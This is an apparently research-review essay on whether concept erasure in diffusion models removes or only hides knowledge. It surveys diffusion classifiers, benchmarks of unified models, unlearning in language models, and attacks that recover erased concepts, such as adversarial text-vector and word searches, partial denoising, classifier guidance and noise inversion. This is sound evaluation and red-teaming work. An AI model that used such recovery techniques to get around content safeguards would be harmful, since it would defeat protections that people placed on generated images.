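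### Using a denoiser as a classifier

A diffusion model has no output for naming things, but it usually predicts the noise in a picture better with an accurate caption than with a wrong one. The diffusion classifier, which Alexander Li and colleagues and Clark and Jaini introduced in 2023, turns this into a recognition test. The experimenter encodes a photograph, adds a known array of noise, and has the denoiser predict that noise once for each candidate label, using the label as the prompt. They repeat this with other noise arrays and at other steps, then choose the label with the smallest average error:

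$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{t_i}\,\bigl\|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_i},t_i,c_y)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in sample $i$, $t_i$ is its step, and $c_y$ is the text encoder's output for a prompt such as "a photo of a church". The weights $w_{t_i}$ let some steps count more than others.

*Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) derives this rule from probabilities. If all the labels are equally likely beforehand, the most probable label for a picture is the one that makes the picture most probable:

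$$\arg\max_y\, p(y\mid z)=\arg\max_y\, p(z\mid y)$$

A diffusion model can't easily compute $p(z\mid y)$, but its noise-prediction error gives a lower bound on $\log p(z\mid y)$. A smaller error therefore suggests a better label. Choosing the label with the smallest error can still give the wrong answer, because the bound may be closer to the true value for one label than for another.

Suppose the photograph shows a church and the two labels are "church" and "tench". The experimenter draws three noise samples and uses each of them for both labels. The errors below are invented, and each is an average over all the numbers in the array:

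| Noise sample | Step | Error with "church" | Error with "tench" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.021 | 0.020 | −0.001 |
| Average | | 0.0610 | 0.0637 | 0.0027 |

With equal weights, "church" has the lower average error, although "tench" did slightly better on the third sample. The errors vary much more between samples than between labels, mainly because a little noise is harder to pick out than a lot. Using the same samples for both labels cancels most of that variation, but the difference of 0.0027 is still only about 1.3 standard errors. If further samples varied in the same way, the same difference would be 3 standard errors with 16 shared samples. Reaching that level with separate noise and steps for each label would take more than 5,000 samples per label.

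This makes the method slow. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) runs it on Stable Diffusion 2 at 50 evenly spaced steps, without dropping unlikely labels along the way. Choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories this way would take at least 50,000 runs of the denoiser per photograph, while an ordinary classifier needs one run. For questions about an object's attributes, the paper uses only steps 800 to 999, where noise hides nearly all the fine detail. *Noise Matters* (2025) describes a variant that instead compares the labels at an early step, with little noise.

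*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* also includes a control that would suit erased models. It compares the diffusion classifier with a CLIP model that has the same text encoder, so any difference between their results must come from how they match text to pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also takes its text encoder from a CLIP model. If an altered version failed to recognise churches but that CLIP model still recognised them using the altered version's text encoder, the text encoder would probably not be the cause of the failure.

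Drawing and recognising seem to improve together during training. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) reports that improving a model's coverage of minority concepts in generation also improves its classification of them. We might therefore expect a model to be poor at both drawing and recognising a rare concept. This doesn't settle whether the two abilities also decline together when someone erases a concept, because erasure changes the weights very differently from ordinary training.

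### Why the name is a poor test after erasure

No published study seems to have run an erased image model as a diffusion classifier and reported how well it recognised the erased concept. SDErasure, an erasure method that Shi and colleagues cite, does use a diffusion classifier, but as part of the erasure. The likely results for UCE and ESD can be inferred from how each method changes the weights, and these results show that such a test would be easy to misinterpret.

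UCE gives the word "church" the keys and values of another phrase, such as "a photo". If the edit were exact, the denoiser would make the same prediction for both prompts on every picture. The model might still pass a test that uses only the labels "church" and "tench". On photographs of churches, the denoiser should usually predict the noise better with a neutral prompt than with a wrong one, so the model would choose "church". On photographs of tench, it would choose "tench". The model would seem to recognise both, although the word "church" would no longer have any connection with churches.

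The classifier has to pick one of the options even if none fits well, as a patient with blindsight does in a forced-choice test. A simple control is to replace "church" with a meaningless string and repeat the test. If the string does as well, the model was only ruling out the tench. Harder alternatives, such as "castle" and "town hall", would probably reverse the result, because either describes a church better than "a photo" does. But UCE leaves everything outside the cross-attention matrices unchanged whichever labels the test uses, so a reversal would not show that the model had lost its visual knowledge of churches.

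ESD could produce something stranger. Let $e$ be the error in the original model's prediction without text, and let $g$ be the change that the word "church" made to that prediction. With the word, the original model's squared error was $\|e-g\|^2$. On photographs of churches the word reduced the error, so on average $2\,e\cdot g$ was greater than $\|g\|^2$. A model that reached the ESD target exactly would instead have the error

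$$\|e+\eta g\|^2=\|e\|^2+2\eta\,e\cdot g+\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

On average this exceeds $\|e\|^2$, the error without any text, by more than $\eta(1+\eta)\|g\|^2$. The label "church" would therefore give a larger average error than no label on photographs of churches. A model that reliably gets churches wrong in this way must still distinguish them from other things, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that it has lost the concept.

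Lu and colleagues' observations suggest that ESD training teaches the model to ignore a concept's name rather than steer away from the concept. If so, the error with "church" would be about the same as the error without text. Adding an empty prompt to a diffusion classifier's labels might therefore help to distinguish these two behaviours, which accuracy alone can't do.

### Recognition without the name

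An experimenter can test for a concept without using its name by having the model match pictures. For example, they could run the denoiser with an empty prompt on pictures of a brick church at night, a white wooden chapel by day and a white castle by day. If its activity for the chapel is closer to that for the church than to that for the castle, colour and light can't explain the match. A failure to match the chapel with the church would be weaker evidence, because an overall measure of closeness may give more weight to light than to the kind of building.

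A classifier fitted to the denoiser's internal features, such as a linear probe, can learn which parts of the activity to ignore, so it may succeed where matching fails. But the experimenter has to supply labelled photographs of churches, and the probe may use them to combine features for towers and windows into a category that the denoiser itself doesn't represent. Matching uses no labels, so its success is harder to explain this way.

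*Noise Matters* also describes few-shot diffusion classifiers, which learn a description of each class from a few examples instead of relying on its name. This would avoid the problem of a name that no longer works. But as with the other searches for an input, the examples could introduce information about churches into the test.

The noise-prediction error itself offers a test without names or labels. Let $L$ be the average error with an empty prompt, measured on photographs of churches and on photographs of other buildings, for both the altered and the original model. Then

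$$\Delta=\bigl(L^{\text{alt}}_{\text{church}}-L^{\text{orig}}_{\text{church}}\bigr)-\bigl(L^{\text{alt}}_{\text{other}}-L^{\text{orig}}_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the altered model has become worse at predicting noise in photographs of churches than general damage would explain. It should be near zero for UCE and larger for gradient ascent, which directly raises the error on the concept. The photographs need heavy noise, because with light noise most of a church is still visible and a denoiser can clean up its edges without any representation of churches.

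### Answering and drawing in unified models

Unified models can answer questions about pictures in words, so researchers can compare their recognition and drawing without any of these workarounds. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. In one example, the prompt for words is "Who is he?" and the prompt for a picture is "Generate an image of him." Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

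The part of GapEval on world knowledge covers animals, plants, landmarks, instruments, literature and culture. These are the scores there for six of the eleven unified models:

| Model | Correct in words | Correct as a picture | Correct both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% |
| Bagel | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2% | 35.5% | 29.9% |
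| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 87.8% |
| Emu3.5 | 60.1% | 58.3% | 47.7% |

Nine of the eleven did better when answering in words than with pictures, by 25 to 51 percentage points. Part of that gap is expected, because answering with a picture takes more information. A model can name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* without knowing what he looks like, but it can't draw him without knowing that.

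Assuming that all three scores cover the same questions, the last column lets us compare how often each model drew the right thing when its answer in words was correct and when it was wrong. Bagel drew the right thing for 59% of the questions it answered correctly in words and 53% of those it got wrong, so the two abilities seem to have had little connection. The 53% is rough because Bagel got few questions wrong in words. For Emu3.5, the rates are 79% and 27%. This larger gap is closer to what one would expect if a model used the same knowledge to answer and to draw, though questions that are hard in either form would also produce such a gap.

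Models sometimes do better at producing a picture than at answering in words. In the questions on instruction following, a model either describes the result of an edit to a picture or carries out the edit. Bagel got 75.7% right when it carried out the edit and 59.2% when it described the result. OmniGen2 got 55.6% and 9.6%.

Wang and colleagues also calculate a gap score from 0 to 100, using a statistical model that separates ability from task difficulty. Overall scores range from 50.6 for GPT-Image-1 to 89.5 for OmniGen2. The score is hard to interpret without the percentages behind it. OmniGen2 has a gap score of 91.6 on the counting questions, even though it failed nearly all of them in both formats, getting about 9% right in words and 3.5% as pictures.

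They then trained models on new or changed facts through only one of the two abilities. This often had little effect on the other ability, and outdated knowledge tended to persist. If deliberate erasure works similarly, a unified model trained to stop drawing churches might still recognise them without difficulty.

*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 300 animals, plants and places. It tested recognition by asking models questions about photographs of them, and drawing by giving models prompts that described each one without naming it. One prompt describes New York's *Charging Bull* as a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica made after the 1987 stock market crash.

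The open unified models with scores on both tests had recognition accuracies from 0.874 (Janus-Pro) to 0.974 (BLIP3o-NEXT), and drawing scores from 0.198 to 0.341. The drawing score is the average similarity between a model's pictures and real ones, as measured by the image network DINOv3, so subtracting it from the recognition accuracy is meaningless. Even two good photographs of the same animal would score below 1. But GPT-Image-1 scored 0.689 for drawing, so scores well above 0.341 are possible.

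Some of the drawing failures may be failures to work out what the prompt describes. A model that doesn't identify the sculpture a prompt refers to will draw the wrong one, even if it could have drawn the right one. Li and colleagues found that drawing scores declined when a description replaced the name. Bagel's score rose from 0.295 to 0.341 when it reasoned in writing before drawing.

### Do separate components explain the gap?

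*Reversing the Flow* (Tong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs for unified models, which can both recognise and draw images. Some connect a language model to a separate diffusion network, often through a small adapter, while others use a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) for both tasks. Tong and colleagues argue that the separate design limits how far knowledge can pass between the two abilities. If they are right, a model with this design may recognise a concept it can't draw simply because one network has learned to recognise the concept and the other hasn't learned to draw it.

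But Bagel uses a single transformer and still has a gap of about 30 points on GapEval's world-knowledge questions, so separation can't be the whole explanation. Two abilities can, however, share a transformer's attention layers without sharing all its weights.

The evidence from models with separate parts is mixed. UniPic2 and UniWorld-V1 both leave an existing vision-language model unchanged and use other components to draw. On GapEval, UniPic2 scored 79.6% when answering in words and 41.2% when answering in pictures, whereas UniWorld-V1 scored almost the same both ways. UniWorld-V1's result is odd because its drawing score on GIR-Bench was 0.302, far below GPT-Image-1's. Some GapEval questions come with a picture, and a model can perhaps pass by more or less copying it. I would not put much weight on UniWorld-V1's result until someone has checked this.

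OmniGen2 gives a better clue. According to Wang and colleagues, its drawing component is based on FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev alone got 57.1% of the world-knowledge questions right, but OmniGen2 got only 35.5%. Either the further training damaged the knowledge in FLUX.1-dev, or the rest of OmniGen2 doesn't pass on the request in a form that the drawing component can use. In the second case, the component still holds knowledge that the whole model can't use, much like what UCE seems to do to an erased concept.

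Tong and colleagues also had Bagel edit a picture, for instance by sharpening it or extending the scene, and then answer a question about it using both versions. This consistently improved Bagel's answers, with no change to its weights. It seems that Bagel can supply something by drawing that it doesn't use when it answers without drawing. That need not be knowledge of particular concepts, though, because a sharper picture is easier for any model to interpret.

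### Drawing what the model cannot describe

A unified model can also draw something accurately but fail to describe it in words. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), Aerni, Swanson and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-5, produce nine famous film posters from memory. They also had it describe the same posters in words, in separate conversations and without access to any pictures. An AI model wrote checklists of what each poster should contain and graded the results, and the researchers verified the grades by hand.

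The descriptions failed 45% of the checklist items and the pictures about 6%. In the poster for the second Harry Potter film, Harry holds a sword. ChatGPT drew the poster almost perfectly, but in its description it wrote that he was holding a wand and added characters who don't appear. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, although the instructions in the prompt were to put accuracy before completeness.

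The ratio probably overstates the difference. Aerni and colleagues couldn't list every character a model might invent, so they added the invented characters they found in a first round of evaluation to the checklists as things that must be absent. Only the descriptions contained such inventions, so the checklists include many mistakes that the descriptions were already known to make. This should affect smaller errors less, such as the wrong object in a character's hand, but those were still about five times as common in the descriptions. The choice of images and models also favoured drawing. They looked for images that people often show but rarely describe, and left out Gemini and Grok because those models couldn't reproduce the posters.

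Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how ChatGPT makes pictures, so Aerni and colleagues repeated the test with two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained both to draw 600 artificial portraits from invented names. The training changed only the language model at the centre of each system, not the parts that encode and decode pictures. Anything the models learned about a face therefore had to be stored in the same network that writes their text.

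The trained models drew the right eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories for most names. When they had to choose these attributes in words, they were about a third as accurate, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing. Multiple-choice questions should have been easier than writing a description. Discarding answers that made no sense probably also raised the models' scores, especially Harmon's.

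Another experiment used 840 simple pictures, with a made-up word for each shape, position, colour and background pattern, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. After training on 80% of the combinations, the models drew most of the others correctly, so they had learned the individual words rather than just memorising whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when it had to say what the position words meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored about 23% on the shape words, compared with 14% for guessing.

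These results make separate components a less likely explanation, because here the new knowledge was all in one network. The cause is more likely that the network was trained to produce pictures from names, but not descriptions from names. Aerni and colleagues suggest something similar for the posters, since a web page is more likely to show a film's title with its poster than with a written description of the poster. They compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer questions about B.

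Someone who tested Janus-Pro only in words would have wrongly concluded that it never learned what a leamasifer looks like. Inferring from a failed prompt that an erased model has lost the concept of a church is the same mistake. But these models failed to describe things from memory, which is different from failing to recognise them. ChatGPT could have described the sword if it had been shown the poster.

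In 2024, West and colleagues described a related pattern in a paper subtitled "what it can create, it may not understand", and called it the "generative AI paradox". It is a paradox by human standards because most people recognise far more than they can draw. GapEval's world-knowledge results mostly follow the human pattern, and modal aphasia reverses it. Both are possible because training can improve a model's ability to name what is in a picture without doing much for its ability to draw from a name, or vice versa.

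### Unlearned language models

In language models too, apparently lost knowledge can show up when only the scoring of a test changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied public models that had undergone unlearning, here training meant to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They did the work during a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

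The usual test for these models has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and unlearning had lowered their accuracy on it towards the level of guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. According to the Infobae news report *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer highest on most of the questions the original model had got right.

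This works much like a diffusion classifier. The experimenter compares how well the model predicts under each option, so the model never has to produce an answer. The test also needs similar controls. A correct answer may read more naturally than the wrong ones, so a model that had never seen the material might rank it highest more than a quarter of the time. Counting only questions that the original model got right could increase this bias, because they would include those with an obvious answer. Running the same comparison on a model trained without the material would show how much of the result comes from this bias.

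Infobae also reports that in some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons to their earlier state brought back the missing answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia gives the number as a few dozen out of about 460,000. So few neurons are unlikely to hold all the missing answers, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the network.

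Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model, which may then be mistaken for knowledge the model had kept. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. Restoring neurons only partly avoids it, because the restored values come from a model that still had the knowledge. The nine models that didn't favour the correct answers may have lost the knowledge, or unlearning may have disrupted the probabilities of the answer texts as well as the choice of a letter.

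## Bringing an erased concept back by another route

A model that recognises churches may still be unable to draw one. A recovery test tries to make it draw one by some route other than the ordinary prompt, such as a specially chosen input, a half-drawn picture or a selected starting noise. Each of these routes also contributes to the image, so a recovered church is good evidence that the model retained the concept only if little of it came from the route. None of the tests in this section change the erased model's weights further. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) does change them to bring concepts back, so it tests relearning.

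### What avoidance and removal predict

The distinction that Lu and colleagues draw between avoidance and removal is easiest to see in terms of guidance. With guidance scale $w$, a diffusion model draws a picture $x$ for a prompt $c$ with a probability roughly proportional to

$$p(x)\;p(c\mid x)^{w}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model would draw $x$ without any prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ measures how strongly the model connects $x$ with the prompt. In avoidance, erasure changes $p(c\mid x)$, so that the word "church" no longer makes pictures of churches more likely. In removal, erasure lowers $p(x)$ for every picture that shows a church. Lu and colleagues define removal this way in the conference version of their paper, as a partial or complete reduction in the concept's *unconditional* likelihood.

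If a method only makes the model avoid churches, another cue should still produce good pictures of them, and the model's other concepts should be largely unharmed. The ordinary prompt should produce varied pictures, because it no longer steers the model towards anything in particular. If the method removes the concept, every cue should fail, and similar concepts may suffer too. The word "church" should then keep producing the same neighbouring concept, because it would still steer the model towards the place where churches used to be.

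Lu and colleagues found that gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce a consistent replacement for the erased concept, while the two forms of ESD produced varied ones. They acknowledge that a consistent replacement can be misleading, because avoidance can also produce one. UCE, for example, is designed to give the erased name the same effect as one particular phrase.

Neither hypothesis is quite about representation. Gradient ascent raises the noise-prediction error on pictures of churches, and a denoiser could make that error large by detecting churches and then predicting the wrong noise. Such a model would hardly ever draw a church under any guidance, so it would count as a case of removal even though it still depended on a representation of churches. The recovery tests are therefore better at showing that a concept has survived than that it has gone.

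The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, averaged over ten kinds of object and three styles. The unedited model scored about 78%. The last column comes from a third-party summary of Lu and colleagues' conference paper, and the other columns come from the preprint.

| Method | Searched text vector | Searched words | Masked picture | Half-finished picture | Added noise | Outside classifier |
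|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 45.6% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 68.5% | 32.5% | 27.7% | – |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

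Like UCE, RECE edits the cross-attention matrices by direct calculation. It then searches for text vectors that still produce the concept and edits the matrices against those too.

### Searching for another input

The first two columns come from searches for a text input that makes the altered model draw the concept. One search can adjust every number in a text vector, while the other can only choose words, which greatly limits how much information about churches it could add. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 word fragments, so each choice adds at most 16 bits, far less than a vector of 768 numbers can hold.

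UCE's 26.8% under the word search is therefore in some ways better evidence than its 71.2% under the vector search, although it is much lower. A handful of words can't describe a church's masonry, though they can name its parts or a similar building. UCE changes how the model responds to "church", but a search may well find that "chapel" or "steeple" still works. A model trained without churches might also assemble something church-like from such words, so even the word search needs to be run on such a model for comparison.

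For RECE, the word search recovered the concept in only 7.2% of pictures, but the vector search recovered it in 58.2%. Anyone who had tried only the word search would have concluded that RECE erased concepts about as well as gradient ascent.

The order is reversed for gradient ascent, with 0.6% for vectors and 6.5% for words. This is odd, because a search that can adjust numbers freely ought to be more powerful than one limited to words. Perhaps the vector search works badly on a damaged model, or perhaps several ordinary words together do something that one unusual vector can't. Either way, the 0.6% partly reflects how well the search worked, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much of the church concept remains in the weights.

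### Pictures that already contain part of the concept

In the masked-picture test, Lu and colleagues hid a central portion of a picture of the concept and had the altered model fill it in. A classifier then judged the whole picture, including the part that the model never touched. If a steeple and a churchyard are still visible around the hole, the classifier may well answer "church" whatever the model puts in the middle. So the high scores for every erasure method, including 61.7% even for the gradient-ascent models, may not mean that the methods failed.

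Lu and colleagues describe what gradient ascent and STEREO put in the hole as having little or no meaning, so the effect of the surroundings can be estimated. If gradient ascent's 61.7% comes entirely from the visible part of the picture, only the 16 points between 61.7% and the unedited model's 77.7% depend on what fills the hole. UCE's 69.1% covers 7.4 of those points, or a little under half. It would be better to measure this directly, either by filling the hole with plain grey and running the classifier, or by cutting out the filled region and having people judge it alone.

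The individual pictures are more persuasive than the averages. A Task Vector model that had lost Van Gogh's style, and that resisted the vector search, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. A model could continue the visible brushstrokes into the hole with only a general ability to extend a texture, but it would need to have stored something about the painting to restore a particular swirl that the rest of the picture doesn't contain.

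The partly denoised pictures raise a similar problem. The original model carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the altered model did the rest. After five steps a picture still looks like noise. Under Stable Diffusion 1.4's usual noise schedule, the array is then the sum of the estimated picture multiplied by about 0.13 and noise multiplied by about 0.99. An array of 16,384 numbers mixed in those proportions can carry roughly 200 bits about the picture, and about 500 after ten steps.

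Two hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen word fragments could hold, but it may be enough to determine that the picture will show a tall building with a pointed top on the left. The work on depth and foreground found that the denoiser has fixed much of the layout by about this stage. The altered model therefore has to add detail to a layout that the original model has largely set.

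How quickly recovery rises with the amount supplied is informative too:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | After 5 steps by the original model | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

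With UCE, the edited model gets more than halfway to the unedited score when the original model draws only a small part of the picture first. We would expect this if the weights could still produce churches and lacked only the instruction to do so. With STEREO, the original model has to draw more of the picture before the score rises, so more of the 21.2% probably comes from the original model's part. Testing a model trained without churches would show how much of each curve general knowledge of buildings can produce. Any score above that level would be evidence of retention.

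### Added noise and an outside guide

Lu and colleagues also tried adding extra random noise after each denoising step while keeping the ordinary prompt. The noise moves the array off its usual path. If the altered model only steers away from churches, the array may reach a region from which the model completes one. The noise contains no information about churches, so this test gives the model less to work from than any of the others.

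It supplies a little through selection, though. They tried seven noise levels, ran the test repeatedly and kept the picture that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. Suppose that extra noise made no difference and each attempt succeeded at the ordinary rate $r$. The best of $n$ attempts would then succeed with a probability of up to

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

For UCE, $r$ is 4.4%, so seven attempts would give 27%. That is more than the 21.9% in the table, so selection alone could explain UCE's result. It can't so easily explain ESD-u's, because an ordinary rate of 1.0% would give only 7%, and Lu and colleagues measured 27.7%.

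The preprint also compares samplers. Most of its pictures came from one that adds no randomness during generation. With a standard sampler that adds a normal amount of noise at each step, the classifier found the concept in 16.9% of pictures for UCE, 20.4% for ESD-x and 13.0% for ESD-u. If these figures don't come from picking the best of several pictures, part of the apparent erasure depended on the choice of sampler, which doesn't affect what the weights contain.

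The test comes with a sketch of a proof that extra noise gives the model a nonzero chance of drawing the concept. The argument rests on the assumption that traces of the concept remain, so it can't be evidence that they do. Gaussian noise also gives every possible picture a nonzero chance in any model, so the size of the chance is what matters.

The classifier test fits the two hypotheses most closely. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, from a partly denoised array, the probability that the picture will show the concept. At each step they calculated which small change in the array would raise that probability, and moved the array in that direction. In terms of probabilities, the direction towards churches is the sum of two parts:

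$$\nabla \log p(z\mid c)=\nabla\log p(z)+\nabla\log p(c\mid z)$$

Avoidance damages only the second part. The outside classifier replaces that part, so it should bring the concept back after avoidance but not after removal. It brought the concept back in 45.6% of pictures for UCE and 3.7% for gradient ascent. With added noise as well, the rates were 75.6% for UCE, almost the score of the unedited model, and only 4.1% for gradient ascent.

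The classifier learned from pictures of the concept, so it carries information about churches into every step. A small classifier probably can't generate a church by itself, as the gradient-ascent result suggests, but it might be able to lead a competent model from "stone building" to "stone building with a steeple". This makes Task Vector's 30.2% hard to interpret. The same models hardly ever completed half-finished pictures of the concept, so either the classifier reaches something that a half-finished picture doesn't, or it supplies more information.

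### Thorough erasure and damage to other concepts

The methods that best resist recovery also do the most harm to the rest of the model. Across the seven methods, the rate at which the vector search recovers the erased concept correlates at 0.92 with recognition accuracy on unrelated concepts. The extremes are UCE, with 71.2% recovery and 75.0% accuracy on unrelated concepts, and gradient ascent, with 0.6% and 52.2%. Seven methods are a small sample, but the pattern is clear enough to need an explanation.

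General damage may also spoil the recovered pictures. If gradient ascent had left churches as recoverable as UCE does, and then harmed them only as much as it harms unrelated concepts, the search should have succeeded in about $71.2 \times 52.2/75.0 \approx 50\%$ of pictures. It succeeded in 0.6%, so general damage is far too small to explain the low rate on its own. This estimate assumes that the search works equally well on both models, and the odd result for words suggests that it may not.

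The other possibility is that concepts share weights, so any change large enough to remove churches must also harm other concepts. Lu and colleagues found that the methods that come closest to removing a concept affect related concepts more. They also ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should weaken Edvard Munch's as well. There is no agreed answer, because nobody has settled what ideal erasure would do.

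But damage to unrelated concepts does not by itself show that an erasure was thorough. A model trained without churches would draw golf balls as well as any other model, so the damage must come from the way current methods work. The tradeoff between preserving unrelated concepts and preventing recovery also varies by method. ESD-u's accuracy on unrelated concepts, 70.4%, is nearly the same as that of ESD-x and RECE, but the vector search recovered the erased concept from ESD-u only about half as often.

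Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. This is well supported for UCE and ESD-x, because models erased with either method produced the concept again under every test. For STEREO and Task Vector, the conclusion depends on the test, and the paper treats the two categories as tendencies that methods can mix.

### Starting noises that lead to an erased concept

A deterministic sampler turns a starting noise into a picture, and inversion works backwards from a picture to a starting noise that would produce it. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used inversion to test nine erasure methods on concepts that included churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench and Van Gogh's style. They reasoned that a model which had really lost a concept should not produce a good picture of it from any *likely* starting noise.

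Rusanovsky and colleagues took pictures of each erased concept, used the altered model to invert them into noise, and then ran the model forwards from that noise. The model reconstructed the pictures well, with an average quality of at least 25 decibels on a standard scale of pixel accuracy, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Reconstructions of churches and Van Gogh paintings were less accurate than those of parachutes, which the researchers attribute to bricks and brushstrokes being harder to reproduce than smooth sky.

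They measured how likely each starting noise $z_T$ was by the negative logarithm of its probability under the normal distribution from which the model ordinarily draws its noise:

$$\text{NLL}(z_T)=\frac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi+\frac{1}{2}\,\|z_T\|^2$$

$D$ is 16,384, the number of entries. They scored each model by measuring how far the noises recovered from pictures of the erased concept were from normal noise, then dividing by the same distance for noises recovered from ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means that the two distances are equal, and successful erasure should make the score large. The highest score was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many altered models scored about the same as the unedited one, and some scored below 1.

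The only part of the formula that varies is $\|z_T\|$, the length of the array. Two arrays of length 128 have exactly the same likelihood, even if one is random noise and the other is a photograph of a church scaled to that length. A small score therefore shows that the recovered arrays have about the right length, but not that they resemble noise in any other way, so it doesn't establish that churches are still among the things the altered models would naturally draw.

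Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten different starting noises for each of several pictures by beginning the inversion from different unrelated photographs. They took this as a sign that full erasure would be hard, because a model would have to stop all of these noises from producing the picture. The average cosine distance between noises was 0.58 for a Van Gogh painting and 0.69 for a tench, whereas the distance between two independent random arrays of this size would almost always be between 0.97 and 1.03. The noises recovered for one picture therefore have a lot in common. What they share may be the picture itself, but it could also come from the inversion method. Comparing noises recovered from *different* pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

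In a test that comes close to a negative control, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small square patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result through a model with churches erased. They then regenerated the shuffled picture and put the patches back in order. The reassembled picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only about 10% lower than the original's, although an image classifier no longer recognised it as a church.

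No model has learned what shuffled churches look like, so inversion alone must have preserved much of the picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful, but point out that the shuffled picture did worse on both of their measures. It was reconstructed at only 15 decibels, and its starting noise was less likely. The likelihoods they give correspond to starting noise with a length of about 126 for the intact church and about 133 for the shuffled one. Random arrays have a length of 128 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so the noise for the shuffled church is some seven standard deviations too long, and even the noise for the intact one is about two too short.

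The altered model therefore handles a real church better than a jumble of patches. But that could reflect its general knowledge of pictures, such as how edges usually continue from one patch to the next. Rusanovsky and colleagues also define memory more broadly than retention requires. They say a model remembers a concept if it can generate it, whether the ability comes from training pictures or from generalisation, so a model that had never seen a church could still count as remembering one.

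Weng (2026) reports in *ErasureBench* that inversion does not need to name the concept to achieve high recovery. Inversion with an empty prompt, or one as general as "image", pushed the benchmark's recovery measure above 50% for nearly all of its everyday categories, such as dogs, horses and trucks.

### Inversion on an untrained network

In 2026, Xiang and colleagues introduced TINA, an inversion test that uses no text, and followed it in August with TINA+. They wanted to know whether erasure removes a model's visual knowledge or only cuts the link from words to pictures. A test with the concept's name in the prompt can't distinguish between these possibilities, because erasure targets that name.

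Taking away the text makes ordinary inversion less accurate. To step backwards exactly from $z_{t-1}$ to the noisier array $z_t$, the experimenter needs an array that satisfies

$$z_t = C_1 z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on the noise schedule. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides, so standard inversion uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ as a substitute. Each substitution causes a small error. Without text the errors build up so much that even the unedited model doesn't return the concept faithfully. TINA instead searches at each step for an array that satisfies the equation.

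With TINA+, Xiang and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this kind of test. They ran inversion on a denoiser with random weights, which had learned nothing, and it still produced pictures that kept enough of the originals' coarse structure to be recognisable.

An even simpler network shows how this can happen. Suppose that a denoiser always predicts zero noise. The second term in the equation then vanishes, and each step backwards only multiplies the array by a constant. For Stable Diffusion 1.4's noise schedule, the constants multiply to about 0.07, so the "starting noise" is

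$$z_T\approx 0.07\,z_0$$

This starting array is the encoded picture with its numbers scaled down. Running the sampler forwards scales them back up and returns the picture perfectly, so the church comes entirely from the starting array, with no contribution from the network.

This trick leaves a trace, because the starting array is far too short. TINA+ checks for it by comparing the squared length of every array on the path with the value that real noising would give on average:

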